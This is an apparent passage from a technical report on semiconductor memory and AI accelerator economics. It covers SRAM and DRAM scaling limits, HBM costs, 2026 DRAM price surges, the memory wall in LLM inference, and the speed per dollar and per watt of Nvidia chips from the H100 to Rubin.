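| N3E | 0.021 | 31.8 (estimate) |
| N2, press reports of 2024 | 0.0175 | 38 |
| N2, TSMC's 2025 array | 0.021 | 38.1 |
| N2, TSMC's 2026 array | not stated | 37.4 |
| Intel 18A | 0.021 | 38.1 |

The 2026 array, which TSMC presented at the VLSI Symposium, is designed for low energy per access and is slightly less dense than the 2025 array. Neither array reduces the cell size.

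N2's arrays became denser because the circuits around the cells now take up less room. The cells in a column share bitlines and read and write circuits, so a longer column needs less of this circuitry per cell. But every idle cell in the column leaks a little current, and the combined leakage can mask the signal from the cell being read. FinFET arrays could hold at most 256 cells per bitline. LaPedus explains that nanosheets leak less relative to the current they carry, so TSMC could raise the limit to 512.

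This kind of gain is limited. An array completely covered by cells of 0.021 square micrometres would store 47.6 megabits per square millimetre. The 2025 array already reaches 80 per cent of that, so removing every supporting circuit could add at most another quarter. If N3E's arrays were as dense as N5's, the 10 to 12 per cent gain at N2 corresponds to density doubling every 34 to 40 years.

Intel's 18A process, which competes with TSMC's N2, reached the same density. The two companies presented their arrays in the same week, and both stored 38.1 megabits per square millimetre with cells of 0.021 square micrometres, according to IEEE Spectrum (2025). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* credited TSMC with a large lead because it compared N2's 38 megabits with an estimate of 31.8 for 18A. Synopsys, which sells chip designs and design software, also reached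 38.1 megabits with the previous generation of transistors, which is further evidence that the gains came from arranging the array better.

Faster SRAM cells have shrunk less than the densest ones. Processors often use a "high-current" version of the six-transistor cell, which is larger but quicker to read. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) reports the phone-chip designer MediaTek's published measurements of how much each kind of circuit shrank between N5 and N2. Logic shrank by 40 per cent, an eight-transistor SRAM cell by 18 per cent and the six-transistor high-current cell by 2 per cent. At that pace, the high-current cell would take nearly two centuries to double in density.

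SRAM therefore takes up a larger share of a fixed chip design at each node. WikiChip Fuse calculates this for a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40 per cent of them in SRAM. On TSMC's 16-nanometre process, the chip would cover 255 square millimetres, with SRAM taking up 17.6 per cent. On N5 it would cover 56 square millimetres, with SRAM taking up 12.6 square millimetres, or 22.5 per cent. On N3 the chip would shrink to 44 square millimetres, but the SRAM would still cover 12.6, or nearly 30 per cent.

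Designers have responded by moving SRAM off the expensive silicon. AMD stacks an extra cache chip on some of its processors, and Hellings suggested making such chips on an older, cheaper process while only the logic moves to the newest one. MediaTek instead built a ten-transistor cell that follows the ordinary layout rules for logic, so it should keep shrinking as logic does. Despite its extra transistors, it is 22 to 63 per cent denser than the standard eight-transistor cell. Magnetic memory cells would take up about a third of the area of SRAM cells, but they are still much slower to write. In the longer run, complementary transistors (CFETs) could shrink SRAM again. IBM announced a research process that uses them in 2026, and More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* lists a 40 per cent improvement for SRAM against 50 per cent for logic.

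### The capacitor in a DRAM cell

According to *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024), the capacitor in a DRAM cell has a capacitance of 6 to 7 femtofarads and holds about 40,000 electrons when full. The bitline, which serves many cells, has a capacitance of more than 30 femtofarads. When the cell's transistor connects the two, the charge spreads over both. A 6.5-femtofarad capacitor that starts half a volt above a 30-femtofarad bitline therefore raises the bitline by only 0.5 × 6.5 ÷ 36.5 = 0.09 volts. A circuit called a sense amplifier detects and amplifies this small change, then writes the value back because reading empties the cell. The charge also leaks away between refreshes, which come about every 32 milliseconds. A cell with much less capacitance would give a signal too faint to read, so the capacitor cannot shrink along with everything else.

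The plates of a DRAM capacitor line the wall of a deep, narrow hole, and the capacitance depends on their area. Halving the area of a cell reduces the hole's diameter to 0.71 of its former value, which reduces the area of the wall at a given depth by the same factor. The hole must then be 1.41 times as deep to restore the capacitance, so each doubling of density doubles the ratio of depth to width.

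The height-to-width ratio of DRAM capacitors is now approaching 100 to 1, with capacitors about 1,000 nanometres tall and a few tens of nanometres wide. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Is DRAM's Future?* compares this with the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, which has a ratio of 6 to 1. Manufacturers have to etch billions of holes for the capacitors without letting them bend or merge, then coat the walls with several flawless layers only a few nanometres thick. Insulators that store more charge per unit of area would help, but they are harder to work with. Sense amplifiers have also become an obstacle, because they must shrink to match the bitlines and become less sensitive as they do.

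DRAM density used to double every 18 months, or grow about 100-fold in a decade. Patel and colleagues find that it only doubled in the decade to 2024. Ma and Patterson look at the capacity of a single chip, which depends on the chip's size as well as its density. Capacity used to quadruple every three to six years, but quadrupling from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than ten years.

Recent DRAM generations have increased density somewhat faster than a doubling per decade. Manufacturers label them 1a, 1b, 1c and so on, all within the "10-nanometre class". Low-power DRAM stored 0.341 gigabits per square millimetre on 1a and 0.447 on 1b, and Ahmad and colleagues estimate 0.59 for SK Hynix's first 1c product. Each step adds about 30 per cent, so density doubles in about five years if the steps come every two years. But products don't always achieve the full gain. Samsung's first chip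 for the next low-power standard, LPDDR6, stores only 0.360 gigabits per square millimetre, partly because the standard requires twice as much of some control circuitry.

### New cell layouts and 3D DRAM

Engineers measure the area of a DRAM cell in units of F², where F is the width of the narrowest line on the chip. Cells have covered 6F² since 2007. TechInsights' *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond* suggests that this layout may not continue below 10 nanometres. Its successor covers 4F², the smallest possible area for a single cell where two sets of lines cross. It needs a vertical transistor, with the bitline below and the capacitor above. The cell is a third smaller, which would allow up to 1.5 times the density if cells filled the whole chip.

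In 2026 Samsung showed a 4F² chip that also puts the sense amplifiers and other supporting circuits on a separate wafer, bonded face to face with the wafer that holds the cells. These circuits had taken up 17 per cent of the chip's area and now add 2.7 per cent. However, the upright transistors leak more, so the cells lose their charge sooner. Samsung did not publish a density. Ahmad and colleagues expect bonded 4F² DRAM in the last years of this decade, no earlier than the generation after 1d.

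Once a cell covers 4F², a flat layout can become denser only by shrinking F. 3D DRAM would avoid this limit by building many layers of cells in a single chip. The capacitors would lie on their sides, so their length would no longer require a deep hole, and density would depend mostly on the number of layers. But a capacitor takes up more chip area lying down. In 1b DRAM, each bit occupies about 2,240 square nanometres, equivalent to a square 47 nanometres wide. A capacitor of the present length on its side would cover a strip 47 nanometres wide and 1,000 nanometres long, so matching today's density would take about 21 layers. Shorter, fatter capacitors would lower that number.

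Flash memory, which keeps its data without power, moved to stacked layers years ago, and its makers now stack more than 300. The best chip that SanDisk and Kioxia have shown stores 37.6 gigabits per square millimetre, more than 60 times as much as the densest DRAM. Part of that lead comes from storing four bits in each cell, which DRAM cannot do. The economics depend on making many layers in one step. SK Hynix can etch a hole through about 120 layers at a time and has to repeat the process for taller stacks. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) report in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that going from 238 to 321 layers gave SK Hynix 44 per cent more memory per wafer for 30 per cent more process steps.

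DRAM makers plan to introduce true 3D DRAM after the 4F² generation, so it is unlikely to reach volume production before the 2030s. Some dates given for "3D DRAM" are earlier because Samsung and some other companies use the term for 4F² chips with vertical transistors.

### HBM: more bandwidth at a higher price per bit

HBM stacks finished chips, so a twelve-chip stack costs at least as much to make as twelve chips. Through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that run through each chip to connect the stack, add to the cost. According to Patel and colleagues, a stack needs more than 1,200 of these wires for signals. They take up so much room that an HBM chip is twice the size of an ordinary DRAM chip with the same capacity. Losses also increase with the height of the stack. If each chip had a 99 per cent chance of bonding correctly, 89 per cent of twelve-chip stacks and 85 per cent of sixteen-chip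 stacks would work.

In 2024, HBM cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. Ma and Patterson calculate that HBM's prices per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth both rose by a factor of 1.35 between 2023 and 2025. For DDR4, an older type of ordinary DRAM, the same prices fell to 54% and 45% of their 2022 levels by 2025.

Buyers pay more for HBM because it delivers data quickly. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 connections, each carrying 8 gigabits a second, for a total of 2,048 gigabytes a second. Samsung's version has reached 13 gigabits a second per connection, or 3.3 terabytes a second per stack. The table gives the maximum for each generation, taken from Ma and Patterson. Products often run below it.

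| Generation | Year | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Capacity per stack (GiB) | Nvidia GPU | Stacks per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 | V100 | 4 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 24 | A100 | 5 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 24 | H100 | 5 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 48 | B100 | 8 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 64 | R100 (Rubin) | 8 |

According to *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026), four chips are enough to provide the full nominal bandwidth of an HBM4 stack, so adding more increases capacity and cost but not bandwidth. The number of stacks is also limited because each one needs space along the processor's edge for its connections.

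Some of HBM4's speed comes from making the lowest chip in the stack, which communicates with the processor, on a logic process. Earlier generations used a DRAM process for this chip. Samsung now uses a 4-nanometre logic process, which costs more but lets the chip run faster at a lower voltage. The memory chips above it use the 1c DRAM process, for which Samsung's yield was only about 50 per cent in 2025.

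### Prices and supply in 2026

The price of DRAM in 2026 has little to do with the cost of making it. Counterpoint, a research firm cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, put global DRAM revenue in the third quarter at nearly $200 billion, 369 per cent more than a year earlier. The number of bits shipped grew by only about 4 per cent. The average price per bit was therefore 4.69 ÷ 1.04 = 4.5 times what it had been a year before. It reached $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte, up from 20 to 30 cents per gigabit earlier. A 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current type of ordinary DRAM, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

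Technology cannot explain a rise of that size. HBM has the steepest recent cost increase on record, and if all DRAM had matched it, prices would have risen 1.35-fold in two years, whereas they rose 4.5-fold in one. HBM's premium has also narrowed, although HBM is harder to make. Counterpoint expected HBM4 to approach $4 per gigabit, only a third more than the $3 that the DDR5 chip now costs. If DRAM cost roughly 25 cents per gigabit to make and sell before the shortage, almost nine tenths of the present price reflects scarcity. This estimate is rough because memory prices swing widely and 25 cents may have been a low point.

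The shortage began in the second half of 2025. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* reports the research firm TrendForce's account. In May 2025 buyers still had more bargaining power, and Nvidia's early talks pointed to lower HBM3e prices for 2026. In the third quarter, cloud companies needed more AI servers than expected and also began to stock up on ordinary DDR5. AI agents, which run many ordinary programs to carry out long tasks, have since added to the demand for ordinary server memory. HBM and DDR5 are made in the same factories, and a gigabyte of HBM uses about twice as much silicon, so making more HBM leaves less capacity for other memory.

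Technology matters more to how long the shortage lasts. When density doubled every 18 months, a factory that kept up with the newest process could make 59 per cent more bits each year from the same number of wafers. The gain falls to 15 per cent if density doubles every five years, and to 7 per cent if it doubles every ten. Extra supply now has to come mainly from new factories, which take years to build. Wong and colleagues write that flash makers have no spare factory space and can grow only by upgrading existing lines. DRAM makers were also sold out.

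Forecasters expect DRAM prices to keep rising, but more slowly. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that ordinary DRAM prices will rise 10 to 15 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2026, then by smaller amounts each quarter in 2027, adding up to between 8 and 31 per cent for that year. HBM4 should cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. Counterpoint expects prices to level off around the middle of 2027.

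DRAM prices are rising more slowly even though industry sources expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two to three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). Several American cloud companies have signed multi-year contracts that limit how far suppliers can raise prices (DRAMeXchange, 2026, *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases*). Price increases are also limited because phone and PC makers are paying close to the most they can afford.

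The cost of memory has already changed what cloud companies spend money on. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47 per cent of the large providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, while the total grows by 98 per cent and then by 50 per cent. If the total was 100 in 2025, it would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027, but spending on everything except memory, including processors, buildings and power, would fall from 105 in 2026 to 95 in 2027.

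Ma and Patterson expect the surge to pass and the earlier trends to resume, with ordinary DRAM getting cheaper and HBM more expensive. DRAM should become much cheaper per bit when the shortage ends, but slow growth in density limits how far its price can fall below the 2024 or 2025 level.

### The memory wall

The memory wall is the point at which a processor's speed depends on how fast memory delivers data, so that faster arithmetic no longer helps. William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term in 1995, and *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) retells their argument. Suppose a processor does one operation per clock cycle and gets 80 per cent of its data from fast memory on the chip and the other 20 per cent from DRAM. If each DRAM fetch takes more than five cycles, the fetches take more than 0.2 × 5 = 1 cycle per operation on average, which is longer than the arithmetic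 takes.

In trends that Gholami and colleagues fitted to 20 years of hardware, peak computing speed grew 3-fold every two years, DRAM bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years these rates compound to about 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold. Part of the growth in computing speed came from using fewer bits per number, which also reduces the bandwidth needed, so the actual gap is somewhat smaller. It is still large at a fixed precision. According to Ma and Patterson, the speed of Nvidia's GPUs on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

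Memory in recent accelerators has fallen behind computing speed more slowly. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) compares Nvidia's A100 of 2020 with its B200, and finds about 7 times the computing speed and 4 times the memory bandwidth. The newer chip can therefore fetch a little over half as many bytes per operation at peak speed. Capacity grew less than bandwidth, rising 3.2-fold by the maxima in the table above, from up to 5 × 24 = 120 gibibytes on an A100 to up to 8 × 48 = 384 on a GPU of the B200's generation. A factor of 1.6 came from using eight stacks instead of five, which is hard to repeat because the length of the chip's edge limits the number of stacks.

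How much this matters depends on how often a program reuses the data it fetches. Gholami and colleagues ran two language models of nearly the same size on one Intel processor. BERT processes a whole text at once, using matrix-by-matrix products, while GPT-2 generates one token at a time. Both needed about the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took far longer because it fetched its weights again for every token.

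The same effect shows up on a GPU built for AI. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gibibytes of HBM (151 gigabytes) that delivers 4.8 terabytes a second, according to *When Is High-Bandwidth Flash Cost-Effective for LLM Inference?* (2026). At 8-bit precision its arithmetic units can do roughly 1,000 trillion MACs a second. Suppose it runs a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each:

- For one user, reading the weights for each token takes 70 ÷ 4,800 = 0.0146 seconds, so the user gets about 69 tokens a second.
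- Each byte feeds one MAC, so the chip does 4.8 trillion MACs a second, half of 1 per cent of what it could do.

Batching raises that share, but the chip also has to store the keys and values of every earlier token in each conversation (the KV cache) and read them at each step. Suppose the model has 80 layers, and each layer stores 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value. At one byte per number, a conversation of 8,000 tokens needs 1.3 gigabytes. The H200 has 81 gigabytes left after storing the weights, enough for 62 such conversations. Each step now reads all 151 gigabytes, which takes 31 milliseconds, so each user gets about 32 tokens a second and the chip produces nearly 2,000 in total. The chip still uses only about 15 per cent of its arithmetic throughput, because memory capacity limits the number of users and bandwidth limits the speed of each one.

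A mixture-of-experts model stores all its weights but uses only some of them for each token. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs at least seven H200s to store it, but if it uses 30 billion weights per token, it reads only 30 gigabytes for one user. The total number of weights determines whether the model fits in memory, and the number a batch uses determines how fast it runs. Larger batches use more of the experts, so batching saves less bandwidth than it does with an ordinary model.

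High-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash chips in the same way as HBM, is another proposal for the capacity problem besides computing inside the memory. SanDisk proposed it, and SK Hynix later joined the work. A stack would hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack. Flash wears out with repeated writing and takes microseconds to respond, so it suits frozen weights but not the KV cache, which changes with every token.

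The bandwidth of high-bandwidth flash is uncertain. Ma and Patterson list 1,638 gigabytes a second for less than 80 watts. *When Is High-Bandwidth Flash Cost-Effective for LLM Inference?* assumes that reading takes 8 picojoules per bit, so that bandwidth would need about 105 watts. The paper allows 20 watts per stack, which could sustain only 281 gigabytes a second. Four such stacks would hold two trillion one-byte weights but would deliver them at less than a quarter of the speed of the H200's existing memory.

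## Performance per dollar and per watt of AI chips

AI chips have kept improving quickly while transistors have hardly become cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more computing speed each year from 2023 to 2025.

Chips can improve faster than transistors get cheaper because processor silicon is a small part of an AI chip's price. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has an 814 mm² die. At the N5 wafer price and the yields assumed earlier for a chip of that size, the die costs $250 to $430, while Epoch puts the price of an H100 in 2025 at $26,000. Memory, packaging and Nvidia's margin make up most of the rest. Doubling the silicon would add less than 2 per cent to the price. Besides new process nodes, *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists three sources of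 faster chips: packages that hold more silicon, circuits specialised for matrix operations, and numbers with fewer bits.

### What a dollar has bought since 2023

For each quarter, Epoch adds up the peak speed of all the AI chips sold and divides the total by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The analysis covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and chips that buyers spend more on count for more in the average. Speed here means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second therefore scores the same as one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations.

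A dollar bought 0.56 trillion of these bit-operations a second in early 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. An exponential fit to the twelve quarters gives growth of 49 per cent a year (90 per cent interval 36 to 66 per cent), or a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave 49 per cent as the current rate in November 2026. The fitted rate is somewhat high, since the first and last quarters alone imply about 40 per cent a year.

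Most of the growth came in one jump. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year, because buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and its price barely moved. It then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, took over. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91 per cent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. The three years of data include only one complete change of generation, so the estimated rate depends heavily on where the period starts and ends.

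| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Share of spending, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 1% |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 1.76 | 26% |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2.33 | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 3% |
| Others | 2.42 | 15% |

Google's and Amazon's chips have such high performance per dollar partly because of how Epoch prices them. The two companies designed these chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include its margin. An outside customer would pay more for a TPU than the table implies. Leaving out the TPU v6e and Trainium2 lowers the average for the last quarter of 2025 by only about 6 per cent.

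Epoch also had to estimate most of the other prices from reported deals and executives' statements, and it generally uses one price per chip for all buyers and quarters. The speeds are peak figures from specification sheets, and real programs often run far slower, especially when they have to wait for memory.

Longer records give somewhat slower growth. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Speed per dollar rose by 41 per cent a year for 16-bit numbers and 31 per cent for 32-bit numbers, based on prices for only about two thirds of the chips. The 16-bit rate includes some gain from shorter numbers, because the paper uses 32-bit speeds for GPUs made before 2016, which had no 16-bit circuits. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that speed per dollar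 has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown by 32 per cent a year. The recent 49 per cent is faster than these rates, but the lower end of its interval is close to them.

### From the H100 to Blackwell

Comparing the H100 with Blackwell helps show where gains come from, because TSMC makes both on closely related versions of its 5-nanometre technology. With 8-bit numbers, the H100 does about 2 petaflops (2,000 trillion operations a second) and the GB200 version of Blackwell does about 5. The GB200 also has special circuits for 4-bit numbers, which the H100 lacks, and does 10 petaflops with them.

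Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast as the H100. A factor of 2 comes from having two dies instead of one, each about as large as a lithography machine can print. The remaining factor of 1.25 comes from more speed per square millimetre. Each Blackwell die holds 104 billion transistors, while the H100 holds 80 billion in almost the same area.

Epoch's figures imply that the GB200 costs about $37,000, or 1.42 times as much as the H100, because it has 2.5 times the H100's bit-adjusted speed but only 1.76 times its speed per dollar. The same calculation gives about $42,000 for the GB300, which has faster 4-bit circuits and does about 15 petaflops.

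| Factor, relative to the H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon in the package | × 2 | × 2 |
| 8-bit speed per unit of silicon | × 1.25 | × 1.25 |
| Using 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers | × 2 | × 3 |
| Price | × 1.42 | × 1.61 |
| 8-bit operations per dollar | × 1.76 | × 1.55 |
| 4-bit operations per dollar, against 8-bit on the H100 | × 3.5 | × 4.7 |

Buyers got twice the silicon for 1.42 times the price. This part of the gain depended on the gap between Nvidia's prices and its costs, because a chip whose price tracked the cost of its silicon could not have improved in this way. Only customers whose models still work well enough with 4-bit numbers can get the gain from using them.

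Counting bits also works poorly for the GB300. A chip normally does twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so the two effects cancel in Epoch's measure. But Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the B300, the server version of the GB300, is 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. By Epoch's measure, which uses the 4-bit speed, the GB300 is a third better value than the GB200. At 8 bits it is worse value, since it costs more and is no faster.

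### Rubin

Rubin is Nvidia's first AI chip made on a 3-nanometre process, and Nvidia now lists racks of 72 as available. It has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times as many as Blackwell. Its two compute dies are around 800 square millimetres each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. The table compares Rubin with the versions of Blackwell that Nvidia sells for ordinary servers, which run slightly slower than the GB200 and GB300. All speeds are for dense matrices, so they include no speedup from skipping zeros.

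| | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | B300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billions) | 80 | 208 | 208 | 336 |
| 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 8-bit speed (petaflops) | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit speed (petaflops) | – | 9 | 14 | 35 |

News reports of Rubin's launch gave a larger improvement. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) described the chip as five times as fast as Blackwell, at 50 petaflops compared with 10. But Nvidia's specifications list the 50 as a "sparse" figure, which a program reaches only if many of its numbers are zero, while Blackwell's 10 is a dense figure. Rubin's sparse figure is 2.5 times Blackwell's sparse figure of 20. Its dense figure of 35 is 3.5 times the GB200's 10 and 2.3 times the GB300's 15.

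The size of the gain also depends on precision. At 16 bits, Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, which matches the increase in the number of transistors. At 8 bits it is 3.5 times as fast, so each transistor does about 2.2 times as much work. Most of that increase comes from a change in the matrix circuits, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. According to Nvidia's description of the architecture, Rubin's cores add up twice as many products for each output in every clock cycle, so a multiplication that took four steps on Blackwell takes two.

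Rubin's price is not public, but by Epoch's method it offers more performance per dollar than a GB300 if it costs less than about $98,000, because its bit-adjusted speed is 2.33 times as high. To match one year of growth at 49 per cent, it would have to cost no more than about $66,000. At that price, a customer who needs 16-bit arithmetic would get almost no more speed per dollar than from a GB300, because Rubin has 1.6 times the GB300's 16-bit speed and would cost 1.6 times as much.

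Memory now adds more to the price of an AI chip than the compute dies do. If HBM4 costs about $4 per gigabit, as Counterpoint expected, Rubin's 288 gigabytes cost around $9,200. Its two compute dies cost $600 to $850 at the rumoured N3 wafer prices if every die works, and perhaps twice that at realistic yields.

### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave the best-known breakdown of progress in AI chips at a 2023 conference. His slides, Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), compare the K20X of 2012, which did about 4 trillion operations a second, with the H100, which did 4,000 trillion. He split the thousandfold gain into four factors:

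| Source of the gain | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 × | 32 × |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 × | 12.5 × |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 × | 3 × |
| Sparsity | 2 × | 2 × |
| Die size | – | 2 × |
| Product | 1,000 × | 4,800 × |

The right-hand column comes from *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, an updated version that Dally (2024) presented to the US National Academies. It extends the comparison to the B200 and shows a gain of about 5,000 times in twelve years. The gain from instructions and sparsity is the same in both versions. The extra factor of almost five came from halving the number of bits again, doubling the silicon and slightly improving the manufacturing process.

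Improvements in the manufacturing process contributed little in either version. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* attributes only a factor of 2.5 in the total gain to the move from 28 to 5 nanometres, which works out at less than 10 per cent a year.

The factor of 16 for number format is expected because the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Moving from 32 bits to 8 therefore makes each multiplier about 16 times smaller. Moving from 8 bits to 4 gave only another factor of 2 on the B200, because the resources needed to move numbers around the chip shrink only in proportion to the number of bits.

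"Complex instructions" are single commands that make the chip do many MACs. Dally's slides give energy figures for an older, 45-nanometre process. Fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its data takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), whatever the instruction does. One 16-bit MAC takes 1.5 picojoules, so a chip that issues a separate instruction for each MAC uses 31.5 picojoules per MAC, nearly all of it overhead. The instruction in Nvidia's first Tensor Cores multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices, which takes 64 MACs and 110 picojoules. Including the overhead, that is about 2.2 picojoules per MAC, or about a fourteenth as much.

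Sparsity lets the chip skip weights that are zero, doubling its peak speed if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Only networks trained or adjusted to fit this pattern benefit. Without the factor of 2 for sparsity, the gain from 2012 to the H100 is 500 times instead of 1,000.

Nvidia also promotes "Huang's law", named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In 2024 he claimed a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this compares 16-bit numbers on the P100 with 4-bit numbers on the B200, and counts sparsity only for the B200. Correcting for both reduces the gain by a factor of 8, to about 130 times, or 84 per cent a year. That is still very fast, but it is growth in speed per package, and the packages also became larger, used more power and cost more.

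### Performance per watt

Energy efficiency has improved more slowly than speed, and at a fixed precision it has nearly stopped improving since 2024. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, estimated that the efficiency of leading chips at 16 bits was doubling about every two years. The H100 did 1.4 trillion operations a second per watt, and the most efficient chip, Meta's MTIA, did 2.1 trillion. Epoch's overview, updated in November 2026, repeats the 40 per cent figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to 29 per cent a year. Its example is closer to the slower rate, since the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, a gain of 32 per cent a year.

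Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's best GPUs improved faster over the whole period from 2007 to 2025, by 55 per cent a year at 16 bits. During that period, Nvidia introduced 16-bit circuits in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017, which together raised speed about tenfold.

The table divides peak speed by each chip's rated power. Nvidia's specification page does not give Rubin's power. The only available figures, 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts depending on the operating mode, come from AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*, a weak source. Nvidia's statement that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs supports this range, since it allows 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the processors, switches and cooling.

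| Trillion operations a second per watt | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power (watts) | 700 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,800–2,300 |
| 16-bit | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7–2.2 |
| 8-bit | 2.9 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 7.6–9.7 |
| 4-bit | – | 9 | 13 | 15–19 |

At 16 bits, Rubin is about as efficient as the B200 despite its newer process, though the range for Rubin is wide enough that its true figure could be a little higher or lower than the B200's. At 8 bits, Rubin is about twice as efficient. Nvidia appears to have devoted the new transistors mostly to low-precision arithmetic. That is a sensible choice for AI, but Nvidia cannot repeat it many times.

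Dally's figures lead to a similar conclusion over a longer period. He gives a 5,000-fold gain in speed and a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2012 and 2024, so power per chip rose fourfold. Number format, sparsity and complex instructions together account for a factor of 800 in efficiency, which leaves only about 1.5 for twelve years of better manufacturing. His factors are rounded, and Nvidia probably used some of the benefit of newer processes to raise clock rates, which uses more energy.

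Nvidia's own claims about whole systems are much larger. For selected workloads, *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* reports up to 50 times as much output per megawatt from Blackwell as from the H100's generation, and up to 10 times as much from Rubin as from Blackwell. Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* notes that a 10-fold claim for Rubin rests on an internal Nvidia test with a two-trillion-weight model, and treats it as a "statement of direction". Nvidia's newer racks suit large models that must answer each user quickly. These models need fast memory and fast links between many chips, and older systems running them sit idle for much of the time.

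Some of this gain is real but doesn't show up in peak speed. Epoch AI's index of how well chips run AI agents accounts for memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The mix of chips in use therefore became about 1.8 times better at running agents per unit of peak speed, a large improvement but far below the factors of 10 and 50.

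Electricity is still a minor part of the cost of running a chip. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculated that an H100 running at full power for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of its price at the time. At 2.5 kilowatts, a Rubin GPU and its share of the data centre would use about $11,000 of electricity over the same period. Efficiency matters more where power is limited, because it then determines how much computing an operator can install.

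### Gains that work only once

Several of the largest factors in Dally's breakdown cannot be repeated, most clearly the gain from smaller number formats. AI chips have gone from 32 bits to 4 in about a decade, and Epoch sees "little or no room to shrink further". Going from 4 bits to 2 would give a further factor of 2 to 4 if networks tolerated it, and 1 bit is the minimum. Del Sozzo and colleagues also consider further cuts implausible.

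More complex instructions would not save much more energy either. On Dally's figures, the overhead of a modern matrix instruction is only 16 to 22 per cent of the energy of its arithmetic, so removing it completely would save less than a fifth of the instruction's energy.

Nvidia has also reduced the chip space given to circuits that AI does not need. Its chips' speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations use, peaked with the H100 in 2022. By the B300, Nvidia had removed most of the dedicated 64-bit circuits, so AMD's competing chip is about 63 times as fast at 64 bits. Removing these circuits frees their space only once, so later generations cannot repeat the gain.

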